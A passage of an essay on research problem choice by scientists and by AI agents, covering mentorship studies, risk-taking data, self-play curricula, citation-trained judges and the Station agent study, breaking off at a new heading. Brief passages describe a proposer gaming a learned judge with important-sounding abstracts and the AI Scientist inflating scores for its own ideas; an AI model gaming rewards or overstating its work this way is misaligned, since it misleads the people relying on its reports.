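Michael Fischbach, a bioengineer at Stanford, developed a framework and a course on problem choice with his late mentor, Christopher Walsh. Stanford News' *How to pick* (2024) describes the framework and traps such as choosing an easy problem or joining a trend late. Fischbach and Walsh begin their 2024 article in *Cell* by noting that scientists often spend days choosing a problem and years solving it. They ask researchers to estimate a project's likely impact along with its chance of success, and to hold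 one feature of the project fixed at a time. They also treat the project as a decision tree, in which researchers reconsider the plan after each result. An agent in a scored environment practises only the later decisions in this tree, after the problem has been chosen.

Feasibility involves other people too. *From 'making lists' to conducting 'well-rounded' studies*, a study of soil microbiologists, uses an older sociological idea, the "do-able" problem. A problem is do-able when the experiment, the laboratory and the wider field fit together. The researcher therefore also has to find funding and convince colleagues that the work is worth doing, whereas a training environment tests only whether the experiment is possible.

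### What a mentor passes on

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that skills like choosing good research problems are mostly tacit, so a novice can't learn them from written advice alone. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives the example of a cyclist who can't explain how he keeps his balance. Polanyi held that an apprentice picks up this kind of knowledge by watching a master at work, and in doing so learns rules that the master could not state.

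Interviews with successful researchers fit this view. *Selection Mechanisms Underlying High Impact Biomedical Research* reports that each researcher relied on one main rule of thumb, but some recognized theirs only well into the interview. They hadn't adopted these rules to have an impact, and the rules differed so much that the interviewers could hardly compare them. Some researchers, for example, ran hundreds of experiments and followed whatever worked.

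Talented students seek out successful mentors, which makes it difficult to measure what a mentor contributes. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, addressed this problem using records of 37,157 mentors and students. They grouped mentors with similar careers, based on 11 measures including field, publications, citations and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. Ma and colleagues assumed that students of similar ability had chosen among these mentors, and that the future prizewinner already had an unusual skill that students could not have seen in the mentor's record.

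Students of future prizewinners were five times as likely to win prizes as other students. After adjusting for other influences, such as the student's own citations and co-authors, Ma and colleagues put the figure at 2.1 times. The result was similar when they counted only students who had graduated at least ten years before the mentor's prize, so the fame from that prize had not helped them find a first job. It may still have helped them later, through nominations or contacts.

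For about ten years after graduation, students whose mentors would later win prizes had weaker records than other students, with 28 citations a year against 37. After that, they had the stronger records, so a reward based on the first decade would have favoured the mentors whose students did worse later.

Ma and colleagues also found that students who chose topics unlike their mentor's did better, as did those who wrote few of their papers with the mentor. In their model, going from no shared papers to only shared papers cuts a student's odds of a prize by nearly four fifths. So the mentors passed on more than a good topic. Brian Uzzi, one of the three researchers, described it to Kellogg Insight as tacit knowledge that people pass on best face to face, and said that students then have to use it to do original work. The data don't show what the skill was, and it could be choosing problems,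 writing clearly or persistence.

Scientists seem to benefit from learning from more than one mentor. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that those who combined the ideas of their doctoral and postdoctoral mentors were more likely to succeed. The postdoctoral mentor mattered more than the doctoral one. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, measured the success of over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and nearby fields by how many doctoral students each later supervised. Having several supervisors helped on the whole. When the supervisors' expertise differed widely, scientists were more likely to supervise many students, but also more likely to supervise none.

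### Judgment by other scientists

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, also explains how scientists can choose well as a group without anyone in charge. In his account, each scientist can judge work in neighbouring fields, so their overlapping judgments cover the whole of science. They judge a result by its plausibility, importance and originality. Polanyi saw that these standards conflict, because requiring plausibility favours conformity and requiring originality favours dissent.

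In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi imagines scientists who can't see one another's results. Each could work for a while on problems invented from what everyone knew at the start, but those problems would run out and no valuable new ones would arise. Something similar happened in the Python self-play of Pu and colleagues, where the solver stopped improving once new tasks ran out. Polanyi's remedy was for each scientist to keep adjusting to what the others had found.

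### Safe problems and risky ones

Scientists compete with the peers who judge their work, which affects the problems they choose. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* summarizes work by Harriet Zuckerman and other sociologists on the trade-off between competition and recognition. It is easier to be first in a small niche, but a crowded field offers more reputation because more people there can recognize the achievement. An established scientist can more easily take the risk of entering a crowded field or working on an entirely new problem.

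Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, measured how cautiously scientists choose problems. In 6.5 million biomedical chemistry abstracts, they counted two chemicals as linked if the same article covered both. From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of the links in new articles repeated a link already in the literature, 12.4% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the literature. These shares hardly changed over the period, even though unexplored pairs outnumbered known ones by 22 to 1 in 1983 and by 188 to 1 in 2008.

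Riskier work received more citations when it succeeded. Foster and colleagues calculated how often it would have to succeed to be worth the risk for a scientist who cared only about citations.

| Type of article | Average citations | Break-even chance of success, relative to a repeat article |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats known links only | 8.38 | 1.00 |
| Adds a link between known chemicals | 11.00 | 0.76 |
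| Adds a new chemical | 12.90 | 0.65 |

Each break-even figure is the average for repeat articles divided by the average for the riskier type, for example 8.38 / 11.00 = 0.76. Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that risky projects succeed this often, and concluded that citations alone don't make up for the risk. Their view of the success rate is a guess, because failed projects leave no articles to count. They also found that the most cited articles, and those by the winners of 137 prizes, contained a larger share of new links and new chemicals. They think scientists occasionally take risks in the hope of exceptional recognition.

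Caution may be sensible as well as self-interested, since many unexplored pairs of chemicals are probably not worth exploring. Daniele Fanelli, who studies research practices, made a related point about another large study by Evans and his colleagues. He told Inside Science that observational data had not yet shown that scientists choose conservative experiments because of policy rather than because the choice is rational.

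Hill and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the further scientists and inventors move from their previous work, the less impact the new work has, a pattern they call the pivot penalty. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an outside review of an earlier version, praises the data but lists other possible explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals want. The penalty is compatible with the finding that students do best on topics unlike their mentor's, because a student who leaves the mentor's topic early can still build up years of expertise in the new one.

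A good problem can go unstudied for decades. In *Postmature scientific discovery?*, Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986) asked why nobody had shown before 1946 that bacteria can exchange genes through a form of sex, a discovery Lederberg himself had made with Edward Tatum. A suitable method existed by 1908, but since the 1870s biologists had classed bacteria as "fission fungi", which reproduce only by splitting. Researchers who saw bacteria vary blamed contamination, so the topic had a reputation for results that nobody could repeat. The question also fell outside the focus of both relevant fields, because bacteriologists concentrated on disease and geneticists on larger organisms.

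Several of the filters described earlier would have rejected this problem, including a gate that requires repeatable scores. The solve rate would have been misleading too, because the 1946 techniques reveal recombination in only about 5% of strains of *E. coli*, the species Lederberg and Tatum used. Someone who tried eight strains at random would have found nothing about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), even though bacterial sex exists.

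Lederberg could take the risk because, as a medical student, he did not need a thesis or a publication. Tatum was established and had other projects under way, so he had little to lose on a long shot that needed few resources. Zuckerman and Lederberg conclude that it is mostly people in these two positions who take on high-risk problems, and that ordinary doctoral students rarely can.

### The streetlight effect in people

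*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that accurate information about past attempts can be enough to narrow people's choices, even without career pressure. The title refers to the parable of someone who searches for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

They give an example with five researchers, five projects and two rounds. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. Researchers who choose the same project each get its full value, and everyone sees the results of the first round before choosing again.

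If nobody knows anything at the start, the researchers spread out over the five projects. Each earns 3.6 on average in the first round and then moves to the best project found, which is worth 11.0 on average, for a total of 14.6. Now suppose everyone knows in advance that one project is worth 6. A researcher who explores another project in the first round gives up 2.4 on average (6 − 3.6) for a 20% chance of gaining 9 (15 − 6) in the second, which is worth 1.8 on average. Exploring would lower each researcher's expected total, so all five take the known project twice and earn 12 each. The chance that someone finds a project worth 15 falls from 67% to zero.

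The harm comes from a result that is good enough to attract everyone but is not the best available. Learning that a project is worth 0 does no such harm, because the researchers avoid it and explore the rest.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the idea with 180 people, mostly students, who searched five mountains for gems in groups of five. When the game revealed a gem of middling value at the start, the share of the other mountains that players explored fell by 38.6 percentage points. Groups earned about 5% less than with no information and were 56% less likely to find a top gem in rounds that had one. Revealing a poor gem had no measurable effect. The harm from a middling gem shrank when only a few players could profit from the same mountain and disappeared when only one could.

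They found the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. They used a database that scores the evidence linking genes to diseases, and compared diseases by the best gene scientists had found before 2000. Diseases with a moderately promising early gene were 16 percentage points less likely to have a later breakthrough than diseases with only weak early genes. A moderately promising early gene delayed the breakthrough by an average of 2.8 years.

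Early finds aren't random, so diseases with moderate ones might differ in other ways. To account for this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that a gene is cheaper to study if mice also have it. Which genes mice and humans share is largely an accident of evolution, but it affects what scientists find first. The results held up under this test. In one of their examples, a 1982 study found a moderate association between a gene and Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol. Scientists pursued that gene for years and identified the real cause in 1999. Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, had a similar number of publications, but its early leads were weak. Scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

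### What a novice gets that an agent may lack

A novice in a laboratory gets at least five things relevant to choosing problems. Self-directed agents mostly lack them, though some would be easy to supply and others may not be needed.

**A mentor who can say no.** The closest equivalent to this mentor in a training loop is the gate, which rejects broken tasks but lets the missing-letters task through. The Guide in Bailey and colleagues' theorem self-play also judges relevance, but only to targets that people have already chosen. A person or a stronger model could also reject dull proposals. Agents can use written advice too, such as Anthropic's *Scientific Problem Selection Skills*, which turns the Fischbach and Walsh article into instructions for an AI model that helps a scientist develop a new project or rescue a stalled one.

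Written instructions can teach the part of the skill that people can state. Agents may also be able to learn the tacit part, because language models learn a great deal from examples that nobody could reduce to rules. An agent could in principle learn from thousands of real vetoed proposals, much as an apprentice does. Laboratories rarely keep such records, so the main obstacle may be a lack of data rather than a limitation of the agent. The mentorship studies also suggest that mentors' influence on an agent should be temporary and come from several mentors, because the students who did worst were those who kept imitating one mentor's choices.

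**Seeing other people's failures.** Students hear about failed projects in meetings and from labmates. Agents could do better, since a program can log every run, and Wang's experiment with coupled wave equations suggested that such records help. But the failures that logs capture are mostly failures of method. A project that worked but interested nobody looks like a success in the log, while a student learns of the failure by noticing that no one cites the paper or asks about it.

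The streetlight results are a reason to consider which records an agent sees, since the harm came from learning about a fairly good option. Several training pipelines keep only successful attempts in their archives, and such archives contain many fairly good options.

**Rejection by peers.** Unlike a verifier, which can reject only answers, a reviewer can say that a sound experiment wasn't worth doing. Some evidence suggests that rejection does scientists no lasting harm and may even help. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compared 475 applicants who narrowly missed a major US health research grant with 453 who narrowly won one, after matching them on earlier grant applications, publications and other traits. Over the next ten years, the near misses had a 16.4% chance of publishing hit papers, compared with 14.0% for the winners. The study doesn't show what the rejected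 applicants learned, or whether they chose different problems afterwards.

Model reviewers could give an agent quick rejections. But if the reviewer and the proposer are copies of the same model, they are likely to share tastes, so their agreement is weak evidence of a good problem. The solver's majority vote in R-Zero has a similar weakness. Human reviewers would be more independent but far slower. Some researchers train judges of research on citation records, which contain a delayed and noisy form of peer judgment.

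A doctoral student who picks a bad problem may lose years, which is a strong reason to spend three months choosing. An agent that can finish a small experiment in an hour has less need for such care. It can often learn more by trying ten ideas than by comparing them in advance, provided a quick experiment can show whether an idea was good. Quick experiments can't show whether a line of research will still matter in ten years, however much computing is available.

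A training environment could still make each choice use up limited resources. An agent might get a fixed budget of GPU-hours for a month-long project, choose its own questions and earn reward only for what it has at the end. It would then have to decide when to abandon a question, which today's one-hour tasks seldom require. But each project would produce only one reward, so learning would be very slow. Historical cases could provide faster feedback. An agent could choose between problems as they stood in 1985, for example, and learn from what happened next, provided that its training data didn't already contain the answer.

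**A stake in the outcome.** Scientists want jobs and recognition, and most want to be right. *Perspectives on scientific error* notes that scientists have careers to consider, families to feed and egos to satisfy, and discusses how errors enter research, starting with the decision about what to study. An agent has no career, which may be an advantage in one respect, because it can try experiments that will probably fail, as the young Lederberg could.

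An agent's reward during training determines which behaviour survives, so a rule that gives no reward for failed attempts makes long shots as unattractive to the agent as they are to a doctoral student who needs a thesis. In Foster and colleagues' data, the chance of a prize seems to keep some scientists taking risks. A training loop would need a deliberate substitute, such as a much larger reward for rare and important successes, and someone would have to decide what counts as important. Alon's "inner voice" is harder to replace. He expects researchers to stay with a problem because they care about the answer, and it is unclear whether an agent needs to care or only needs a reason to persist.

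### Human choice as a standard

One objection is that human scientists are a poor model to copy. In the studies above, they mostly repeat established links, crowd around middling early results, and in one case leave a feasible problem alone for nearly forty years because a label discouraged them. Incentives are part of the cause. In FQxI's *Risky Business*, a 2026 article about caution in science, the biologist Carl Bergstrom says that junior scientists face incentives that push them away from rigorous norms. An agent trained to imitate scientists' usual choices would reproduce the effects of these incentives, even though it earns no salary.

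The reply is right about scientists' average choices, but the same studies also contain a better guide, which is scientists' later judgments. Their first choices are often timid, while the judgments they make after a result has proved useful do favour riskier work. Foster and colleagues could see that prizewinners chose differently only because other scientists had eventually decided whom to honour. The gene study could identify the early work on Tangier disease as a detour only because someone later found the cause. A standard built from hindsight would therefore be less biased than one built from what scientists chose at the time.

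Prizes and citations, which judge a problem in hindsight, are also influenced by fashion, and they miss good questions that nobody took up. Bacterial sex was already a good problem in 1940, but it would have scored zero on both measures.

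## Giving agents a measure of importance

Scientists may wait years to learn whether a problem was worth choosing, but a training loop may have to sort thousands of proposed tasks in a day. Researchers have therefore tried faster ways to judge importance. Some ask a language model what people would find interesting, some train a model to predict citations, and one recent study measures what theorems singled out by mathematicians have in common. A reference set can also direct practice, but only toward abilities that somebody has already chosen, while these measures could in principle rate a task that nobody foresaw.

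### Asking a language model what people find interesting

A proposer can generate endless learnable tasks, none of them worth learning. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new positions. They doubt that a formula for interest would help, because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For instance, an agent rewarded for novelty can produce endless solutions that differ only on the surface. They instead use language models, which have learned from vast amounts of text in which people write about what interests and bores them.

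OMNI picks practice tasks from a list in two steps:

1. It looks for tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. For each task it keeps two running averages of the success rate, one that reacts quickly and one that reacts slowly, and the gap between them measures learning progress. Leaving aside some adjustments, a task with averages of 30% and 20% scores 0.1. A task that depends on luck has two nearly equal averages and scores about zero, which avoids the trap that caught DiCode. A falling success rate also counts, so the agent returns to skills it is forgetting.
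2. A language model reads which tasks the agent already does well and predicts which others people would find interesting to learn next. The system multiplies the chance of picking a boring task by 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. They counted 15 tasks as interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring versions of these with a number attached, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent could never complete. If the 105 possible tasks all had equal learning progress, the interesting ones would get 14% of the practice without the language model and 99% with it. The table shows how many tasks the agents learned to complete at least 20% of the time.

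| How the system chose tasks | Tasks learned, of 105 | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Average success rate on the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 3% |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 42% |
| By learning progress and a language model | 82 | 14 | 56% |

The agents trained with the language model's advice also learned more of the boring tasks, though they seldom practised them, presumably because the interesting tasks require much of the same gathering. In a second game, with 1,364 tasks, the three methods learned one, four and eight tasks. Replacing the language model with an oracle that knew which tasks were interesting made almost no difference.

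That near-perfect agreement shows that GPT-3, the model used in the Crafter test, could recognize redundant tasks. The researchers had decided which tasks were interesting, and in every version of the test the boring tasks repeated, combined or reworded the interesting ones. The test didn't measure whether GPT-3 could tell a valuable new skill from a useless new one, which is the difference between the help desk's invoice question and its missing-letters task.

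### Judging new tasks against an archive

*OMNI* ends with a simulated kitchen in which GPT-4 wrote the tasks as well as judging them. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, extended this to whole environments, for a small wheeled robot in a physics simulator. Their system keeps an archive of every task it has tried, solved or not, and repeats this cycle:

1. It picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the ones most similar to it. A language model reads them and proposes a new task that should be both learnable and interesting.
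2. The model writes Python code for the simulated world, the reward and a separate test of success. If the code fails to compile, the model gets up to five attempts to repair it.
3. A second prompt compares the finished task with its closest neighbours in the archive and asks whether it is novel, surprising, diverse or worthwhile. The system discards tasks that fail.
4. An agent trains on the task, starting from the agent that solved the most similar earlier one. If it fails, the model can make the task easier. After a fixed number of tries, the task enters the archive as a failure.

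The second check is needed because the proposer sees only a few old tasks at a time, and models often judge ideas better than they generate them. Faldor and colleagues compare the process to a researcher who has an idea after reading a few papers, then searches the literature to see whether it is new.

In one run, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed at six, and the second check rejected one. After the robot learned to cross one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both. When a robot couldn't get through an obstacle course, the system proposed one with fewer obstacles. The success tests were less reliable. Fifty people who watched the robots agreed with the tests 72.7% of the time.

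Faldor and colleagues then removed the judgments of interest, leaving only the archive and the aim of learnability, and the tasks became significantly less varied. They also extended *Enhanced POET*'s measure, which counts the new challenges a system eventually solves, by counting a task only if a language model rates it as interesting compared with the tasks already solved. The full system did best on this measure too, but the result is partly circular, since one language model's judgments guided the system and another's scored it. The researchers trained a separate agent for each task and didn't test whether the training improved any agent's performance on other tasks.

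### The AI Scientist's scores for its own ideas

Jeff Clune, who worked on both OMNI systems, also helped develop the AI Scientist, which proposes research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers. In the first version (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *The AI Scientist*, 2024), a language model starts from working code for a small experiment and adds ideas to an archive one at a time. For each idea, the model writes an experimental plan and scores the idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. It then searches a database of papers and discards any idea too close to published work.

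One idea was to improve a small network that generates two-dimensional point patterns, such as a dinosaur, by splitting it into two branches, one for overall structure and one for local detail. The model rated the idea 9 for interestingness, 8 for feasibility and 8 for novelty. After the system ran the experiments and wrote the paper, its automated reviewer scored the paper 5 overall and rejected it. The reviewer followed a conference's guidelines, and papers accepted at that conference average about 6. Lu and colleagues thought the direction was well motivated, but suspected that the method worked for a different reason from the one given in the paper. They warn that language models tend to overestimate the interestingness, feasibility and novelty of their own ideas.

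The design allowed reviews of finished papers to inform later ideas, which might have corrected the inflated scores, but the developers generated all the ideas first to save time. The novelty check was lenient too. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the underlying model, 49 of 51 ideas passed.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the released system on energy-efficient recommendation algorithms. They concluded that the three scores looked arbitrary and that the system never used them. Only the yes-or-no novelty label affected what happened next, and the system labelled all 12 ideas novel. Two of the 12 were seed ideas that Beel and colleagues had supplied knowing they weren't new, and another was micro-batching, a standard training technique. They blame these mistakes on the system's keyword-based literature search. This was a single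 small test with a 2024 model, but it illustrates how an agent can score ideas for interest without using the scores.

Later versions kept the request for interesting ideas. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) prompts the model for "high-impact research ideas resembling exciting grant proposals" that an academic lab could afford, and tells it to consider each proposal's quality, novelty and feasibility. One of the system's three submissions to a conference workshop scored above the average acceptance threshold. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and people had picked the most promising of the system's outputs at each stage. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) still lists "naive or underdeveloped ideas" among the system's common failures.

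*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared the idea stages of several such systems on 40 topics, with three language models as judges. When GPT-5.4 generated the ideas, the original AI Scientist's were the most feasible, at 7.90 out of 10, and the least original, at 4.69. Another agent, prompted to be bold, scored 7.16 for originality and 4.37 for feasibility. Prompting for interesting ideas but starting from working code seems to lead to safe ones. The judges' ratings agreed only modestly with those of human experts, with rank correlations between 0.36 and 0.39, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The benchmark also doesn't score importance, so an unimportant idea like the missing-letters task could still rate well for originality, feasibility and clarity.

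### Learning from citations

A language model learns what is interesting indirectly, from the text it is trained on. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model directly on how scientists responded to papers. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and use citations as evidence of that impact.

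The 720,341 pairs were drawn from 2.1 million papers, with both papers in a pair coming from the same narrow field and a similar date. One paper in each pair had more citations than the other, by at least eight and by at least 30% of the larger count. A paper with 30 citations could therefore be paired with one that had 20, but a paper with 100 could not be paired with one that had 80. Physics supplied 83% of the pairs. The judge, a language model, reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, reasons in writing, and predicts which paper has more citations. It is trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct predictions.

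Models often favour whichever option comes first, so the test shows each pair in both orders and gives credit only if both answers are correct. Guessing at random each time would score 25%. On 1,000 unseen pairs, training raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 58.1% to 77.3% and a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, without special training, scored 81.6%.

A judge could do well on such a test for bad reasons, and Tong and colleagues checked several of them:

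- **Date.** Matching papers by date stops the judge from simply choosing the older one. To make sure that it wasn't remembering papers it had read, the researchers also tested it on papers published after the release of the model they had started from. The 30-billion-parameter judge scored 81.4%, up from 69.6% before training.
- **Author.** Famous researchers collect citations whatever they write. In 541 pairs, both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, in the same quarter and the same narrow fields.
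- **Topic.** Some subjects are simply popular. In 245 pairs, a program that compares the meaning of texts found the two papers closely related.

Training still improved both models by 8.3 to 11.8 points on the author and topic tests. The skill also carried over to peer review, where the larger model picked the better-reviewed conference submission in 88.5% of pairs. However, each pair matched one of a year's best-rated papers with one of its worst-rated. In biology, which was not in the training data, the larger model's accuracy rose only from 65.0% to 70.6%.

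These tests rule out the crudest shortcuts, but the judge has learned to predict attention, which is only part of importance. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential only after years of neglect. Citations also don't measure practical value, so an invoice study that removed a third of one help desk's work might never earn one. And the papers in each test pair differed by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the larger count, whereas a researcher choosing what to do next usually has to compare more similar options.

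### Training a proposer on the judge

Tong and colleagues then used the judge to train a proposer. The proposer reads the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and writes the title and abstract of a follow-up. It produces eight ideas for each paper, and the 4-billion-parameter judge compares every pair, 28 in all. An idea's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats, so one that wins five comparisons gets 5/7. This avoids scoring ideas in isolation, which is harder than comparing two.

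Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, judged the ideas by majority vote. They preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter proposer's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time when the starting papers came from later months than those used in training. Training also raised the proposer's average win rate against ideas written by the three models from 30.3% to 54.2%.

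Much of this gain didn't depend on citations. When the researchers trained the same proposer using the 4-billion-parameter judge from before its citation training, the proposer's ideas still beat the untrained version's 73.0% of the time. Training the judge on citations added 8.5 percentage points. Apparently, training a model to please almost any judge makes its abstracts more attractive to other judges.

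The evaluation has the same weakness as the reward, because both rely on a language model to predict which of two abstracts would get more citations. The judge learned from real papers, where the work itself limited what an abstract could claim. The proposer writes an abstract in the style of a finished paper without having done any work, so it can claim whatever sounds best. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they neither ran experiments on the ideas nor checked their feasibility. The choice of starting papers also adds a bias, because a proposer that practises only on extending popular work never has to find a neglected question.

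Scientist World's idea training rewarded small measured improvements on questions that people had already chosen. Tong and colleagues' proposer has more freedom to choose a question but gets no feedback on whether its answer works.

### What mathematicians single out

Mathematics allows a closer look at what people value, because a formal library records each theorem, its proof and everything the proof depends on. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) compared possible measures of interest with the choices of mathematicians in Mathlib, the main library for the proof language Lean. These choices were 3,205 theorems that contributors had listed as main results in a file's documentation, the theorems on four curated lists, and 1,684 named theorems, such as Fermat's little theorem.

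The measures fall into three groups. Some describe the statement, such as its length, how new it is compared with earlier results, and how unlikely it is under a language model. Others describe the proof, such as its length relative to the statement, the depth of the chain of earlier results it depends on, and the mix of subfields it draws on. The rest measure how much later theorems use the result. Gangloff also asked a 32-billion-parameter language model to rate how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem.

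The table gives the share of theorem pairs that each measure ranked correctly. Each pair has one theorem that people singled out and one from the same subfield that they didn't, and a measure is correct if it ranks the first higher. Random guessing would get half the pairs right.

| Measure | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use by other theorems | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
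| Proof length relative to statement | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Height of the chain of earlier results | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| All statement and proof measures combined | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Language model, reading the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Combined measures plus language model | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

The combination of measures did better than any single one, although several automated systems for mathematics rely on just one. Later use was the weakest measure, and adding it to the combination changed almost nothing. People tended to single out theorems whose proofs were long relative to their statements and rested on deep chains of results from several subfields. They were less likely to choose a statement that surprised a general language model, which is a reason for caution about treating surprise as a sign of interest.

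The three sources mostly agreed. A single set of weights for the measures kept between 91% and 99% of each source's predictive signal, and giving algebra or probability its own weights made predictions worse. Individual authors had small, stable tastes of their own. To test whether the measures could anticipate choices, Gangloff used them to rank theorems in earlier versions of the library that were not yet on the lists. The theorems that curators added within the next two and a half years had a median rank around the 88th percentile. The language model did better, but Gangloff attributes its advantage on curated lists to knowing which results people teach and survey.

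The measures are less useful for an agent choosing what to work on. Most of the informative ones describe the proof, which an agent doesn't yet have when it is deciding whether to pursue a conjecture. In a separate sample of 20,144 ordinary mathematics papers, features of the statement alone ranked 52.9% of pairs correctly, barely better than chance, compared with 66.9% for the language model. A single measure would also be easy to game. For example, a claim that a particular 60-digit number is prime takes one line to state and may take a long proof to check, but it would interest almost nobody.

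Another test checked whether the measures could distinguish a theorem from duller variants of it. A language model wrote the variants for each of 1,467 selected theorems, for example by weakening the result or restricting it to a special case. Using only features that didn't leak hindsight from the surrounding text, the combined measures identified the real theorem 33% of the time, compared with 21% for guessing. Even this small gain came from learning how the language model builds its variants. The measures can distinguish a main result from a routine lemma, but hardly the best version of a result from a mediocre one.

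### Rough measures against difficulty alone

All these measures learn from what people have already valued, so they may favour whatever resembles past work. A judge trained on the biology of 1940 would probably have given Lederberg's question about bacterial sex a low score, for the same reasons that biologists ignored it. Success on papers from the following year doesn't rule out this bias, since research fashions usually change little in a year.

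They can also reward ideas that only sound important. Suppose a proposer describes the help desk's missing-letters task as "robust classification of corrupted text in low-resource settings". A judge that reads only an abstract might well prefer it to a plain question about invoices, though the work is the same. The AI Scientist's scores were inflated even though its model wasn't being trained to raise them, and a proposer that is trained on a judge's rewards will find such phrases much faster.

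The case for using a rough measure anyway is that solve rates mislead too, as the coin-toss problems and the needlessly complicated theorems showed. In OMNI's tests, a crude judgment of interest raised the number of tasks learned from 55 to 82. Bailey and colleagues' Guide kept their theorem proposer on track even though the proposer was training against it. People had to revise the Guide's instructions along the way, which is probably unavoidable when a judge is used as a reward.

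This reply is convincing for weeding out worthless tasks. There is good evidence that OMNI's judge could recognize repetition, and Gangloff's measures separated main results from ordinary lemmas fairly well. The reply is much weaker for choosing among respectable problems, where the theorem measures nearly failed and nobody has tested the citation judge on close calls. It also depends on how the loop uses the judge. OMNI used it to filter a fixed list, which can't adapt to exploit the judge's mistakes. A research curriculum could similarly reward the proposer for difficulty and checkable quality, and use a judge that has no effect on the reward to veto dull tasks. Repeated rounds of selection would still favour tasks the judge wrongly approves, but more slowly than training the proposer directly on the judge's verdicts. None of these studies compared research agents trained with and without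 such a filter, so its benefit for research remains a guess based on games and theorems.

One of Gangloff's findings suggests a measure that needs no judge. Definitions behaved differently from theorems. Nothing in a definition's form predicted well whether contributors would list it as a main one, but its later use predicted this somewhat better. Gangloff proposes that an exploring agent keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by how much they turn out to help. A research agent could treat its own tools, datasets and questions the same way, giving more weight to those that its later successful projects build on. This would reward foundational work whose value would not be clear from an abstract. But it would count only usefulness to the agent's own work, so an agent that had spent a year on missing letters would rate its tools for that topic highly, whether or not the topic mattered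 to anyone else.

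## What agents do when they choose their own directions

A judge of importance would matter less if agents already picked good problems on their own. In several 2026 studies, researchers gave agents a broad question and no score, then examined what they pursued. Most of these agents got their question from a person and chose the rest themselves, including the hypotheses, the experiments and when to stop. They ran on general-purpose models that had not been trained on tasks they proposed themselves. The results therefore show the tendencies agents would have at the start of a curriculum, but not how training on one would change them.

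### Station

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) uses Station, a simulated research community of six agents. Three run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. In each round, called a tick, every agent takes one turn. It can describe an experiment for a coding assistant to run, write to the other agents, or submit a paper to a shared archive, where an automatic reviewer decides whether to accept it. An agent stays for at most 150 ticks, and a successor can inherit its name and private notes. A run lasts 300 ticks, without internet access or human help.

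The questions came from three papers that a leading AI conference had picked for talks:

- Does a game-playing agent form internal plans while it solves a box-pushing puzzle?
- Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure that could help to predict them?
- How do recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry a memory forward, represent time?

Station's agents received the question and the materials, such as a trained model to examine, but not the findings. Before any run, Du and Chung split each paper's findings into 10 to 12 claims. Afterwards, GPT-5.5 counted how many of these claims the agents' final report both stated and supported with experiments. One of the planning paper's authors checked six reports without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with 64 of GPT-5.5's 66 judgments.

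The table shows the average share of claims recovered. The comparison systems were OpenAI's Codex, with one agent delegating work to others, and the AI Scientist-v2, which Du and Chung tried with three models.

| Question | Station | Codex | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a game-playing agent | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Structure in language-model outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
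| Time in recurrent networks | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

The lead is large, but its cause is unclear. Station combines models from three companies, while each comparison run used one. Du and Chung matched the systems on experiment time, but Station still wrote at least about twice as much text as Codex. Some of the models may also have seen the planning paper in training, though asking them directly didn't recover most of its findings. Time was apparently not the limit, since Station reached an average of 61.2% by tick 100 and the last two thirds of each run added almost nothing to the count.

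### Holding agents to their plans

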